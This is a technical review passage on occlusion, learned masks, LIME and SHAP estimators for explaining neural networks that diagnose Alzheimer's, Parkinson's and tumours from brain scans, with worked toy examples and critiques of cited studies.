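Occlusion maps can also be scattered. In *Predicting categorical and continuous Alzheimer's disease outcomes from a single MRI scan*, Ma, Pabalan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict scores on a standard test of memory and thinking, and mapped how much occlusion raised the squared error across all the patients with Alzheimer's disease. The large increases were in the temporal, parietal and frontal cortex, the hippocampus and the amygdala, which fits the disease. But they fell in many small spots that didn't follow the borders of the brain's folds, so averaging over an atlas region would mix spots that mattered with tissue that didn't.

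An occlusion map's concentration can also depend on the people scanned. *Validating Deep Models for Alzheimer's 18F-FDG PET Diagnosis Across Populations* (2025) applied occlusion to a classifier of positron emission tomography scans that show glucose use. On example scans from the archive used in most Alzheimer's research, the occlusion scores were strong and local. On scans from a Latin American group, where the classifier performed worse, they were diffuse and in different places. The authors suspect differences in anatomy or image intensity between the groups. The comparison is only visual, and the two sets of maps explain different outputs, since the first group had three diagnoses and the second had two.

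### When either hippocampus is enough

The earlier example with two hippocampi gave each side a small score. In a stricter version, atrophy on either side is enough for the diagnosis. Let a and b be the evidence of atrophy in the left and right hippocampus, each between 0 and 1, and let the probability of disease be

p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

A patient with severe atrophy in both hippocampi has a = b = 1, so p = 1. Covering the left hippocampus with healthy tissue sets a to 0, but p stays at 1 because b is still 1. Covering only the right one also leaves p at 1. Both hippocampi therefore score zero, although they are the only parts of the scan that the network uses. Covering both lowers p from 1 to 0.

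Switching to a gradient map doesn't help, because the derivative of p with respect to a is 1 − b, which is also zero for this patient. If the evidence is slightly weaker, with a = b = 0.9, then p = 0.99 and covering one side lowers it by 0.09. Input times gradient also gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The advice to use gradients where relevance is spread out therefore doesn't apply to duplicated evidence.

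The opposite error occurs if the diagnosis requires atrophy on both sides, so that p = a × b. With a = b = 1, covering either hippocampus lowers p from 1 to 0. Each hippocampus therefore scores 1, and the scores add up to 2 although the output is only 1. Occlusion scores are not shares of the output, even when they are divided by their total, as in the table above.

Covering regions in pairs would expose the duplication. An atlas of 110 regions has 5,995 pairs but only 55 mirror-image pairs, so covering both sides at once is a quick check. It detects duplication only between mirror-image regions, not in cortex where many neighbouring areas can stand in for one another.

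Chattopadhyay and colleagues encountered this problem in real data. They trained networks to detect six brain pathologies that autopsies later confirmed, and many of the maps favoured one side of the brain, although none of the pathologies does so on average. They point out that occlusion scores a feature while its counterpart on the other side is still visible, so it might pick up asymmetry. That can't be the whole explanation, because their SmoothGrad maps, which don't use occlusion, were lopsided for every pathology. The maps for Lewy bodies, a type of protein deposit, were lopsided with all methods, but that network had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two groups) of only 0.54, where guessing gives 0.50, so there was very little for the maps to explain.

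### Simulated atrophy in a healthy brain

A researcher can add evidence of disease to a healthy scan instead of removing it from a patient's. Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) did this to check LRP maps in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*. They trained a network on grey matter maps from 663 people, corrected for age, sex, head size and scanner strength, and tested it on 1,655 people from three other groups.

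The researchers ran the occlusion check on one healthy person's scan, which showed a hippocampus of the expected size and had a 20 per cent predicted probability of disease. They moved a cube 20 voxels (30 mm) wide across the brain and halved the grey-matter intensity inside it to simulate tissue loss. At each position they recorded the new probability and the total relevance in the LRP map.

The probability rose in the same brain areas that the average LRP maps had highlighted. The total relevance peaked when the cube just touched the most important areas, so it formed a ring around them. Dyrba and colleagues infer that the network reacts more to thinning of the grey matter than to an even loss. The ring could equally be a reaction to the artificial step in intensity at the face of the cube, as they also mention. They call the results preliminary because the computing effort limited the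 test to one person, and they compared the maps only by eye.

Other results from the study make a focus on the hippocampus credible. LRP assigned more relevance to smaller hippocampi. The correlation between volume and relevance was −0.87 for the main network and ranged from −0.88 to −0.44 across ten further networks trained on parts of the data. Hippocampal volume alone also separated patients from healthy people about as well as the network did, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for the network.

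### Masks found by optimisation

A cube or an atlas region has a shape that the user chose in advance. A method called meaningful perturbations instead searches for the shape. It gives every voxel a mask value m_i between 0 and 1 and blends the scan with the replacement r:

x′_i = m_i·x_i + (1 − m_i)·r_i.

A value of 1 leaves the voxel alone and 0 replaces it completely. The method then looks for the mask that minimises

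f(x′) + λ₁ Σ|1 − m_i| + λ₂ Σ|∇m_i|^β.

The first term is the output for the altered scan, which should fall. The second penalises every voxel replaced, which keeps the mask small. The third penalises abrupt changes in the mask between neighbouring voxels, since the optimiser could otherwise change the output with scattered points that match no anatomy. The user chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂ and the exponent β. The optimiser updates the mask through repeated backward passes through the network, so this perturbation method needs access to the network's derivatives, as gradient maps do.

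Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, applied learned masks to a classifier of Alzheimer's disease that used maps of grey-matter probability. They replaced masked areas with a grey-matter probability of 1, so the mask restores grey matter in as few places as possible until the network classifies a patient as healthy. They computed one mask for a whole group of patients for each of five networks trained on different parts of the data. In all five, the most strongly masked regions included at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus, the strip of cortex beside it.

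Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues also made masks for single scans. A mask learned on one scan lowered the network's predicted probability of disease to 0.11 on average when applied to another scan of the same patient, but only to 0.58 on scans of other patients. This is good evidence that the masks capture something specific to a person and not just a general way to fool the network. However, the masks depend on settings that the researchers chose largely by looking at the results, and one value they tried produced a mask that covered nearly the whole brain.

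Kan, Aliev and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of 3D CNNs for Brain MRI Data Classification*, used blurring to hide parts of the scan. Their network distinguished men from women with an accuracy of 0.92 in scans of 1,113 healthy young adults. They learned separate masks for men and women, then tested the network on scans that showed only the tissue selected by a mask. Accuracy was 0.59 with either mask and 0.82 with both combined, while always answering "woman" would give 0.54. They conclude that the two masks together contain all the necessary information, but 0.82 is well below the original 0.92. They also didn't test a random mask of the same size, which might have done as well.

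Kan and colleagues report that their masks overlapped almost perfectly with Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, with Dice scores (1 is complete overlap) of 0.93 to 0.94. Munroe and colleagues looked at the same maps and found them visually dissimilar. The overlap was probably high because Kan and colleagues set the cut-off to remove everything outside the brain. Three maps that each keep most of the brain will overlap whatever they show inside it. Grad-CAM took under a minute and the learned masks took several hours, and Kan and colleagues recommend trying Grad-CAM first.

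A mask can also preserve the network's output instead of destroying it. *NeuroMask* (Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2019) starts from random mask weights and hides as much of the image as possible while keeping the prediction the same. Its loss has terms for the prediction, the size of the visible part and smoothness. Alzantot and colleagues tested it only on photographs and judged the results by eye. Munroe and colleagues describe a study that applied this type of learned mask to brain scans, keeping the fewest regions that still gave high accuracy for Alzheimer's disease and autism.

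The two hippocampi show why the choice between destroying and preserving matters:

| Rule in the network | Occlusion, one side at a time | Smallest mask that removes the diagnosis | Smallest mask that preserves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrophy on either side is enough | Both score 0 | Covers both | Keeps one |
| Atrophy on both sides is necessary | Both score 1 | Covers one | Keeps both |

Occluding one hippocampus at a time misses evidence that is duplicated in both, because the network can still make the diagnosis from the other one. A mask optimized to remove the diagnosis finds this evidence, since it has to cover both. A mask optimized to preserve the diagnosis shows only one hippocampus, and which one may depend on the random starting values, so a reader can't conclude that the network ignored the other.

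Navaratnarajah and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating their search for tissue that is enough to preserve a stroke diagnosis. Their method cuts the scan into four random boxes and tests which of them can preserve the diagnosis. It raises the score of the boxes that succeed and cuts them up further. It then starts again with new random cuts and combines the results, so if either hippocampus were enough on its own, both should receive some score over many repetitions.

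## LIME: a linear model fitted around one scan

Occlusion hides one part of the scan at a time, so it misses evidence that also appears in another part. LIME hides many parts at once, in random combinations, then uses regression to estimate how much each part contributed. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME as a method for any classifier, because it needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

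### The algorithm

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default procedure for images:

1. Split the image into superpixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels that are close in both position and colour.
2. Make 1,000 masked copies. For each copy, toss a fair coin for every superpixel to decide whether to keep or replace it. The default replacement value is the superpixel's own mean colour. A list of ones and zeros, z′, records which superpixels the copy z has kept.
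3. Run the network on every copy and store the output f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight π_x(z), which is larger for copies closer to the original image x.
5. Fit a linear model g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … to the outputs, with one coefficient for each superpixel.
6. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the simple model g that minimises

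L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))².

L is the squared difference between the outputs of the network and the linear model, summed over the copies, with closer copies weighted more. Ω penalises complexity. In the original version, it keeps the linear model sparse by allowing at most K nonzero coefficients. Finding the best K superpixels exactly is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with Lasso, a regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of those K by least squares.

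The default image software uses ridge regression instead, which shrinks coefficients without removing any. Every superpixel therefore gets a coefficient, and the map looks sparse only because it displays a few of them. Five highlighted patches look the same whether their coefficients are 0.3 or 0.003, so the map should be shown with the coefficients.

The weight is π_x(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. By default, the software compares only the lists of ones and zeros, so the weight depends on how many superpixels the copy keeps. If it keeps a fraction k of them, the default weight is exp(−8(1 − √k)²).

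### A scan with two parts

Suppose a scan has only two parts, which gives four possible copies.

| Parts kept | Output | Equal weights | Weights that favour the intact scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the second | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |

The first part adds 0.4 when the second is missing and 0.2 when it is present. A linear model has only one coefficient for the first part, so it can't represent both effects. If all four combinations are weighted equally, each part's coefficient is the average output with that part minus the average output without it. The coefficients are 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 for the first part and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for the second. The intercept is 0.25, and the model misses each of the four outputs by 0.05.

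The weights in the last column make the fit more accurate near the intact scan. The linear model's error is now 0.013 on the intact scan and 0.133 on the empty copy, and its coefficients fall to 0.24 and 0.14.

Occlusion would score the parts 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. LIME's coefficients approach these scores as the weight concentrates on the intact scan, provided the empty copy's weight shrinks faster than those of the other two masked copies. The fit then depends almost entirely on the other three outputs, which a linear model can match exactly. For example, if the intact scan has weight 1, each copy with one part has weight ε and the empty copy has weight ε², the coefficients are 0.2 + 0.2·ε/(1 + ε) and 0.1 + 0.2·ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1 they are 0.218 and 0.118, and with ε = 0.01 they are 0.202 and 0.102. If all three masked copies had the same tiny weight, the coefficients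 would instead be about 0.27 and 0.17.

For the two hippocampi from the previous section, occlusion scores each one 0 if atrophy on either side is enough for the diagnosis, and 1 if the diagnosis requires atrophy on both sides. LIME with equal weights gives each 0.5 under both rules. LIME therefore detects the duplicated evidence that occlusion misses, but you can't tell from its coefficients which rule applies.

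### How close the copies are to the scan

With the default settings and about 100 superpixels, LIME's linear model mostly describes how the network behaves far from the patient's scan, despite the word "local" in the method's name. Because coin tosses decide which superpixels to remove, about 95 per cent of copies keep between 40 and 60, and their weights range only from 0.34 to 0.67. A run of 1,000 copies will almost never include one that keeps 70 or more.

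Because the weights vary so little, each coefficient is close to the difference between two averages, as in the example with equal weights. The linear model therefore describes how the network responds to half-masked brains, which are unlike anything in its training data. Ribeiro and colleagues' original sampling scheme is better in this respect because it also chooses the number of parts to keep at random, so some copies stay close to the scan.

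Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the network is strongly nonlinear even near the scan. They suggest measuring how well the linear model reproduces the network's outputs on the masked copies and showing this to the user. The linear model accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in the outputs in the two-part example with equal weights, but only 67 per cent for either version of the two hippocampi.

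LIME sometimes agrees with gradient maps. According to Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis, if the network is linear and the replacement value is zero, a superpixel's LIME score is the sum of weight times intensity over its pixels, which is the same as summing input times gradient. They also found in experiments that, for sufficiently smooth models, LIME scores resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel.

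### Parkinson's disease and brain tumours

Magesh, Myloth and Tom (2020) applied LIME to DaTscans in *An Explainable Machine Learning Model for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease*. In these scans, a radioactive tracer binds to dopamine transporters in the putamen and caudate, two structures deep in the brain. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine-producing cells, so these structures look smaller in patients. The study used 642 scans, one each from 430 patients and 212 healthy people.

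They took a single slice from each three-dimensional scan, number 41 of 91, because it showed the two structures most clearly. They enlarged it to 224 × 224 pixels for VGG16, a network already trained on everyday photographs, then retrained the network's last two convolutional layers and trained new final layers. Accuracy on the 63 test images was 92.0 per cent. The 95.2 per cent in the abstract comes from raising the threshold for a diagnosis from 0.5 to 0.83. They appear to have chosen that threshold from the test results, and the gain is two more images classified correctly.

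The LIME maps highlighted the putamen and caudate in both groups. For some patients, the highlighted patches were more distorted and extended into nearby areas. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the network had also learned signs of disease around the shrunken structures. They judged the maps only by eye.

The agreement with anatomy is weak evidence here because these structures are the bright part of the image. Replacing a patch of dark, nearly uniform background with its own mean or with black barely changes the image, so the background could hardly get high scores. Rahman and colleagues also criticise the study for not justifying its choice of LIME and say the result needs further validation.

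Recent tumour classifiers are much more accurate, but there is little more evidence for their maps. Iftikhar, Anjum and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable CNN for brain tumor detection and classification*, trained a network on a collection of 7,023 MRI images to recognise three types of tumour and healthy brains. It reached 99.21 per cent accuracy on held-out images and 94.72 per cent on a second collection of 3,264. They used Grad-CAM to decide which layers to remove, and LIME and SHAP as additional checks on the final version. They report that LIME highlighted the area around the pituitary gland for pituitary tumours and the attachment to the brain's outer membranes for meningiomas. They describe example images and do not measure how far the highlighted areas overlap with the tumours.

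In *BrainFusionNet*, Ahad, Song and Li (2026) combined a convolutional network, a transformer and a recurrent unit and reached 98 per cent accuracy on two public collections. They say they compared the LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM maps with expert annotations, but they give no score and don't state how many images or experts they used. They also treat agreement between the three methods as a sign of reliability, but it is a weak sign because all three could highlight a conspicuous tumour for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

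None of the three studies reports how well the linear model fitted the network's outputs, although every LIME run produces the data needed to check this.

### Why superpixels suit brain MRI badly

LIME can only highlight the pieces the segmentation software produces. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared four segmentation methods on biological images and found that the highlighted areas varied strongly with the method. Quickshift, the default, agreed least with the areas people marked as relevant.

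Quickshift was designed for colour photographs and places each pixel in a space of three colour values and two coordinates. An MRI scan has one grey value per voxel, so a program that expects colour receives that value three times. *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME*, a 2020 paper on identifying electronic devices from their radio emissions, notes that multiplying all pixel values by a constant changes the balance between colour and distance in quickshift. MRI intensities have no fixed scale, so two scans of the same brain can produce different superpixels even before the network runs.

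Edges in MRI are also less clear than in photographs. *Image Segmentation of Brain MRI Based on LTriDP and Superpixels* (Wang, Qi and Shen, 2020) reports that uneven grey levels and blurred edges often distort superpixels. *SMBFT*, a paper on a new segmentation algorithm, adds that superpixels from traditional methods can contain several tissues. The border between the hippocampus and the amygdala, for example, is hard to find because both are grey matter and have similar intensities on a T1-weighted scan.

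A clear edge on an MRI scan may not be the relevant border, because different types of scan show different borders of a brain tumour. For this reason, *Pseudo-label refinement using superpixels for semi-supervised brain tumour segmentation* (2021) recommends one type for outlining the whole tumour and two others for its core. A LIME map of the same patient could therefore change with the scan used to divide the image into pieces.

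The default of replacing a superpixel with its own mean makes this worse, because superpixels are fairly uniform by design and the replacement may remove very little. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that an important superpixel can then score near zero. An enlarged ventricle would stay dark in every copy, as it can under blurring, and LIME would score it as unimportant.

Splitting a structure into several superpixels also lowers its score. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 only if an entire shape is visible. If the shape spans p superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). For a network that detected the hippocampus this way, LIME would give the hippocampus a score of about 1 if it were a single superpixel, but about 0.125 for each piece if the software cut it into four.

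### Supervoxels and atlas regions

Existing software can group voxels into supervoxels that extend through several slices. *Robust superpixels using color and contour features along linear path*, published in 2019, extended a superpixel method to three dimensions and tested it on scans of 80 tumour patients. With a single label for each supervoxel, about 98.5 per cent of voxels could be labelled correctly, but most of those voxels lie outside the tumour and are easy to label.

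Choosing the number of supervoxels is harder. *An Iterative Spanning Forest Framework for Superpixel Segmentation* (2018) divided brain volumes into 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 pieces. In a scan of 9.8 million voxels, like those of Tinauer and colleagues, 1,000 pieces would average 9,800 voxels each. A hippocampus has roughly 3,000 to 4,000 voxels at that resolution, so a single piece could contain all of it along with surrounding tissue. With 10,000 pieces, the hippocampus would span about four, but the linear model would have ten times as many coefficients as the number of copies LIME makes by default. The data alone couldn't determine that many coefficients, so their values would depend partly on the ridge penalty.

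Atlas regions avoid this problem. With 110 regions, the default 1,000 copies provide about nine outputs per coefficient. The borders no longer depend on the intensity scale, although they do depend on accurate registration. However, regions differ greatly in size and the default weights ignore size, so a copy without the left amygdala gets the same weight as one without the left middle temporal region. According to *Image Segmentation*, a documentation page for the LIME program VisuaLIME, the default distance is a poor measure when segments differ greatly in size, and users should calculate the distance between the images themselves.

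LIME can also explain a model that uses measurements of atlas regions instead of the scan. Rahman and colleagues describe a study that applied it to a brain-age model of this kind. LIME's scores for the white-matter volumes of parts of the frontal and temporal lobes were strongly correlated with age. Masking such a model's input changes numbers in a table instead of painting over patches of the scan, but the explanation does not apply to a model that reads the voxels directly.

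A person or a second network can also draw the superpixels. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets the user select them by hand, so a radiologist could outline each hippocampus. *Deep Superpixel Generation and Clustering for Weakly Supervised Segmentation of Brain Tumors* (2022) trains a network to generate superpixels, starting from LIME's explanations, and locates tumours better than those explanations do. Hand-drawn superpixels favour what the radiologist already expects, because anything left in one large background superpixel can't receive its own score.

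LIME can't explain some kinds of model behaviour, however the image is divided into pieces. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain. The same problem arises in brain imaging when a network recognises the scanner from the brightness or sharpness of the whole image. Each region would carry a little of that signal, and none of the coefficients would identify it.

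## Shapley values and the SHAP estimators

Occlusion and LIME scores don't always add up to the change in the network's output, but Shapley values do. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a brain scan, the players are regions, and the winnings are the difference in output between the intact scan and a copy with every region replaced.

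### The formula and an example

Let M be the number of regions and v(S) the network's output when only the regions in the set S are intact and the others hold replacement values. The Shapley value of region i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all M! orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. The second bracket is the amount that region i adds when the regions in S are already intact. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a region adds over all the orders in which the regions could be restored.

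Suppose a network diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from the hippocampus (H), the temporal cortex (T) and the ventricles (V). Its probability of disease for one patient depends on which regions are intact:

| Intact regions | None | H | T | V | H, T | H, V | T, V | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Three regions have six possible orders. In the order H, T, V, the hippocampus raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, the temporal cortex raises it to 0.60 and the ventricles raise it to 0.70.

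| Order | Added by H | Added by T | Added by V |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, T, V | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| H, V, T | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| T, H, V | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| T, V, H | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| V, H, T | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| V, T, H | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The Shapley values sum to 0.6, the full change from 0.10 to 0.70. Removing one region at a time from the intact scan gives 0.2 for H, 0.1 for T and 0.1 for V, which sum to only 0.4.

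The missing 0.2 comes from evidence found in both the hippocampus and the temporal cortex. The hippocampus adds 0.4 when the temporal cortex is missing but only 0.2 when it is intact, because the network already has part of the same evidence. Occlusion credits this shared 0.2 to neither region, since either can supply it when the other is gone. Restoring one region at a time to an empty scan counts the shared 0.2 twice, giving 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 0.8. The Shapley value splits the shared 0.2 equally between the two regions.

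A Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of any particular change to the scan. Removing the hippocampus from this patient's scan lowers the probability by 0.2, but its Shapley value is 0.3, which no order in the table gives exactly. Occlusion with healthy tissue is better suited to estimating how the diagnosis would change if the hippocampus alone were healthy.

### Why these scores and not others

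Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and based it on three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores and a base value, which is the output with everything removed, add up to the network's output for the scan.
- Missingness: a part that is already absent from the scan scores zero.
- Consistency: if the network changes so that a region adds at least as much as before in every combination, the region's score doesn't fall.

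They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one score per part, only Shapley values have all three properties. It follows that a region that never affects the output scores zero, and that two regions with the same effect in every combination score the same.

Occlusion lacks local accuracy, and rescaling its scores doesn't fix the underlying problem. Rescaling the scores in the example to sum to 0.6 gives the hippocampus 0.3 and the temporal cortex and ventricles 0.15 each. The temporal cortex should score higher than the ventricles, because it adds three times as much as they do whenever the hippocampus is missing and never adds less.

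Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the credit in simple cases. In one, a sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley values are 1 and 1. Removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, so occlusion would give each symptom −3. The answers of 30 people agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. This shows that the division seems fair to people who know exactly how the model works, but it is harder to give people that knowledge of a network with millions of weights.

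The proof covers only how to divide the credit and takes the outputs v(S) as given. If a black patch makes healthy tissue look diseased to the model, Shapley values will still divide the misleading change in output in a consistent way.

### Estimators that alter the scan

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of regions, which is 8 outputs for three regions but more than 10³³ for an atlas of 110. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

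Permutation sampling follows the table of orders directly. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes it as an average over a small sample of all orders:

1. Start with a copy of the scan in which every region holds replacement values, and run the network.
2. Draw a random order of the regions.
3. Restore the regions one at a time in that order, running the network after each step, and record the change in output for each region.
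4. Repeat with new orders and average each region's changes.

The changes within any one order add up to the full difference, but a single order can divide that total wrongly among the regions. The order H, T, V alone would give 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Averaging it with its reverse, V, T, H, gives the exact answer in this example, because evidence is shared only between pairs of regions and each region in a pair comes before the other once. More complicated sharing needs more orders.

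KernelSHAP uses regression instead, like LIME. Lundberg and Lee describe it as a version of LIME with different settings. It has four steps:

1. Make copies of the scan with random sets of regions replaced, and run the network on each.
2. Give a copy that keeps k of the M regions the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k)·k·(M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions out of M.
3. Fit a linear model with one coefficient for each region, and force it to match the outputs for the empty and the intact scan exactly.
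4. Read off the coefficients as estimates of the Shapley values.

With three regions, all six partly masked copies have the same weight, so the fit is easy to check by hand. Taken alone, the copy that keeps only the hippocampus gives a coefficient of 0.4, and the copy that lacks only the hippocampus gives 0.2. The best fit is midway between them, at 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.2 for the temporal cortex and 0.1 for the ventricles.

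LIME with equal weights on all eight copies gives the same three coefficients here, but its linear model predicts 0.75 for the intact scan instead of 0.70. LIME's coefficients also differ from the Shapley values when three or more regions share evidence. If any one of three regions is enough for a diagnosis, the Shapley values are 1/3 each, while LIME with equal weights gives 1/4 each. For the detector that responds only when all four pieces of the hippocampus are present, each piece has a Shapley value of 0.25, compared with 0.125 from LIME, so the Shapley values add up to 1. Like LIME's coefficients, Shapley values are the same whether one hippocampus is enough or both are necessary.

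KernelSHAP and LIME also learn from very different copies of a scan. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that drawing copies in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights is equivalent to choosing which superpixels to keep by coin toss and then weighting the copies. If copies of a scan with 100 superpixels were drawn in proportion to those weights, only 8 per cent would keep 40 to 60 superpixels, as nearly all of LIME's copies do, and 59 per cent would keep at most 10 or at least 90. KernelSHAP therefore learns much more from nearly complete brains than default LIME does, but also more from nearly empty ones, which are the least like the training data.

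In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, KernelSHAP estimated Shapley values more accurately than permutation sampling for the same number of model runs. Part of the advantage came from a penalty that pushes weak coefficients towards zero. Their proof assumes no penalty, so a region scored as exactly zero with the penalty may still have a small effect. They used 50,000 altered copies of a single handwritten digit image to explain it. Hierarchical, graph-restricted and learned estimators are designed to reduce that number.

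### Estimators that use backward passes

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP need access to the network's internal calculations, and they usually score every voxel. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, the backward method that compares a scan with a reference scan:

1. Run the network on the scan and on the reference, and store the value of every unit in both runs.
2. For each nonlinear unit, divide the difference in its output between the two runs by the difference in its input. This ratio is called a multiplier and takes the place of the derivative.
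3. Combine the multipliers from the output back to the voxels with the chain rule.
4. Multiply each voxel's result by the difference between its intensity in the scan and in the reference.
5. Repeat for other references and average the maps.

The multiplier avoids the plain gradient's saturation problem because it is the average slope over the whole change (0.053 in the earlier example) rather than the slope at the end point (0.0025).

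But DeepSHAP only approximates Shapley values. Suppose a unit subtracts one intensity from another and sets negative results to zero, ReLU(a − b), with a = 3 and b = 1 in the scan and both 0 in the reference. The output is 2. DeepSHAP gives a score of 3 to a and −1 to b. The exact Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5, because they average over both orders of adding the inputs, and b has no effect when it is added first. Both pairs add up to 2, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the error. Lundberg and Lee state that the method treats the inputs as independent and the deep network as linear.

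GradientSHAP is closer to integrated gradients:

1. Pick a random reference scan from a set, such as scans of healthy people.
2. Pick a random point on the straight line between the reference and the scan being explained.
3. Compute the gradient at that point and multiply it by the difference between scan and reference.
4. Repeat many times and average.

Some software also adds noise to the scan, as SmoothGrad does. With many repetitions, the result approaches integrated gradients averaged over the references. In the ReLU example, the result is also 3 and −1. Integrated gradients can divide the output differently from Shapley values because they change all the voxels together along one line, instead of averaging over orders in which the voxels change one after another.

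A "SHAP map" may therefore be a gradient map. Reviews often separate the two families by how much computation they need. *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2023), for example, contrasts methods that need a single pass back through the network with methods that need many altered inputs. SHAP can fall into either group, depending on the estimator. The 52 uses of SHAP that Rahman and colleagues counted therefore can't all count as uses of perturbation methods, and a paper that reports only "SHAP values" for a network leaves out the most important detail, which is the estimator.

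DeepSHAP also has DeepLIFT's problem of choosing reference scans. Siegel and colleagues found difficulties with three obvious choices for DeepLIFT. A large, representative set of references takes too much computation for three-dimensional scans. A reference of zeros reduces DeepLIFT to input times gradient, and zero isn't a meaningful comparison because in a brain scan it stands for non-brain tissue or scanning errors. (The equivalence is exact only for ReLU networks without added constants, called biases, but the objection to zeros applies to any network.) A mean scan is an arbitrary choice, but they used one anyway, averaged over 10,000 training scans.

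Lundberg and Lee's derivation shows that the mean would be the right reference if the voxels were independent and the network linear, but voxels in brain scans are not independent and deep networks are not linear. DeepSHAP also multiplies by the difference between the scan and this overly smooth reference, so folds of cortex that lie in an unusual place can get high scores if the network is even slightly sensitive there. Averaging over many real people avoids the blurred reference but again increases the computation, since each reference adds another backward pass. Siegel and colleagues preferred SmoothGrad to DeepLIFT because of these practical problems, although they counted DeepLIFT among the reliable gradient methods.

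### Voxels, regions and tables

The estimator doesn't settle what a SHAP score means. It also matters which model the researchers explained and which inputs they scored.

Some studies score individual voxels. Zahedipour, Saniee Abadeh and Shojaei (2026), in *Alzheimer's disease prediction via an explainable CNN*, trained a three-dimensional network on 70 scans of Alzheimer's patients and 70 of healthy people, each cropped to 80 × 80 × 80 voxels. They used DeepSHAP to score each of the 512,000 voxels, then combined the scores by region using brain-area masks. Because each scan has its own map, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate solutions, to find a single mask of the regions important for the disease. The final mask names regions, but the study never ran the network on a scan with a whole region removed. It also provides little evidence of how stable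 the network itself is, because it had only 140 scans, 15 per cent of them for testing.

KernelSHAP or permutation sampling can instead remove and score whole atlas regions, as in the example with H, T and V. A region's score can differ from the sum of its voxels' scores, because Shapley values depend on how the researcher divides the scan. Suppose again that any one of three regions is enough for the diagnosis, so that each scores 1/3. If an atlas merges two of them, the merged region and the third region each score 1/2, although the scan and the network are unchanged. A finely divided structure can therefore receive more of the shared credit than an undivided one. This makes SHAP scores from studies with different atlases hard to compare.

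In the third use, software measures brain regions in the scan, and SHAP explains a conventional model that takes the resulting table as input. Bloch and Friedrich (2022), in *Machine Learning Workflow to Explain Black-box Models for Early Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, extracted the volumes of brain regions from one scan each of 1,700 people. Their models included random forests, which average many decision trees. One task was to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment (memory or thinking problems that don't yet interfere with daily life) would develop Alzheimer's disease. Of these people, 319 did and 400 remained stable. For the random forest, the most important inputs were the volume of the amygdalae and the score on a cognitive test. The Shapley values correlated moderately to strongly with older measures of importance.

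As with LIME on such tables, the explanation covers only the measurements in the table. It can't show that a network relied on the outline left by skull removal, because the table doesn't include that outline.

SHAP values computed from a table of regional brain measurements can look like an explanation of a deep network. In *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging*, Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on grey-matter maps from 818 people. For each person, they calculated the reconstruction error and the average grey-matter intensity in each atlas region. They then trained a random forest for each diagnostic group to predict the error from the regional intensities, and applied SHAP to the forest rather than to the autoencoder.

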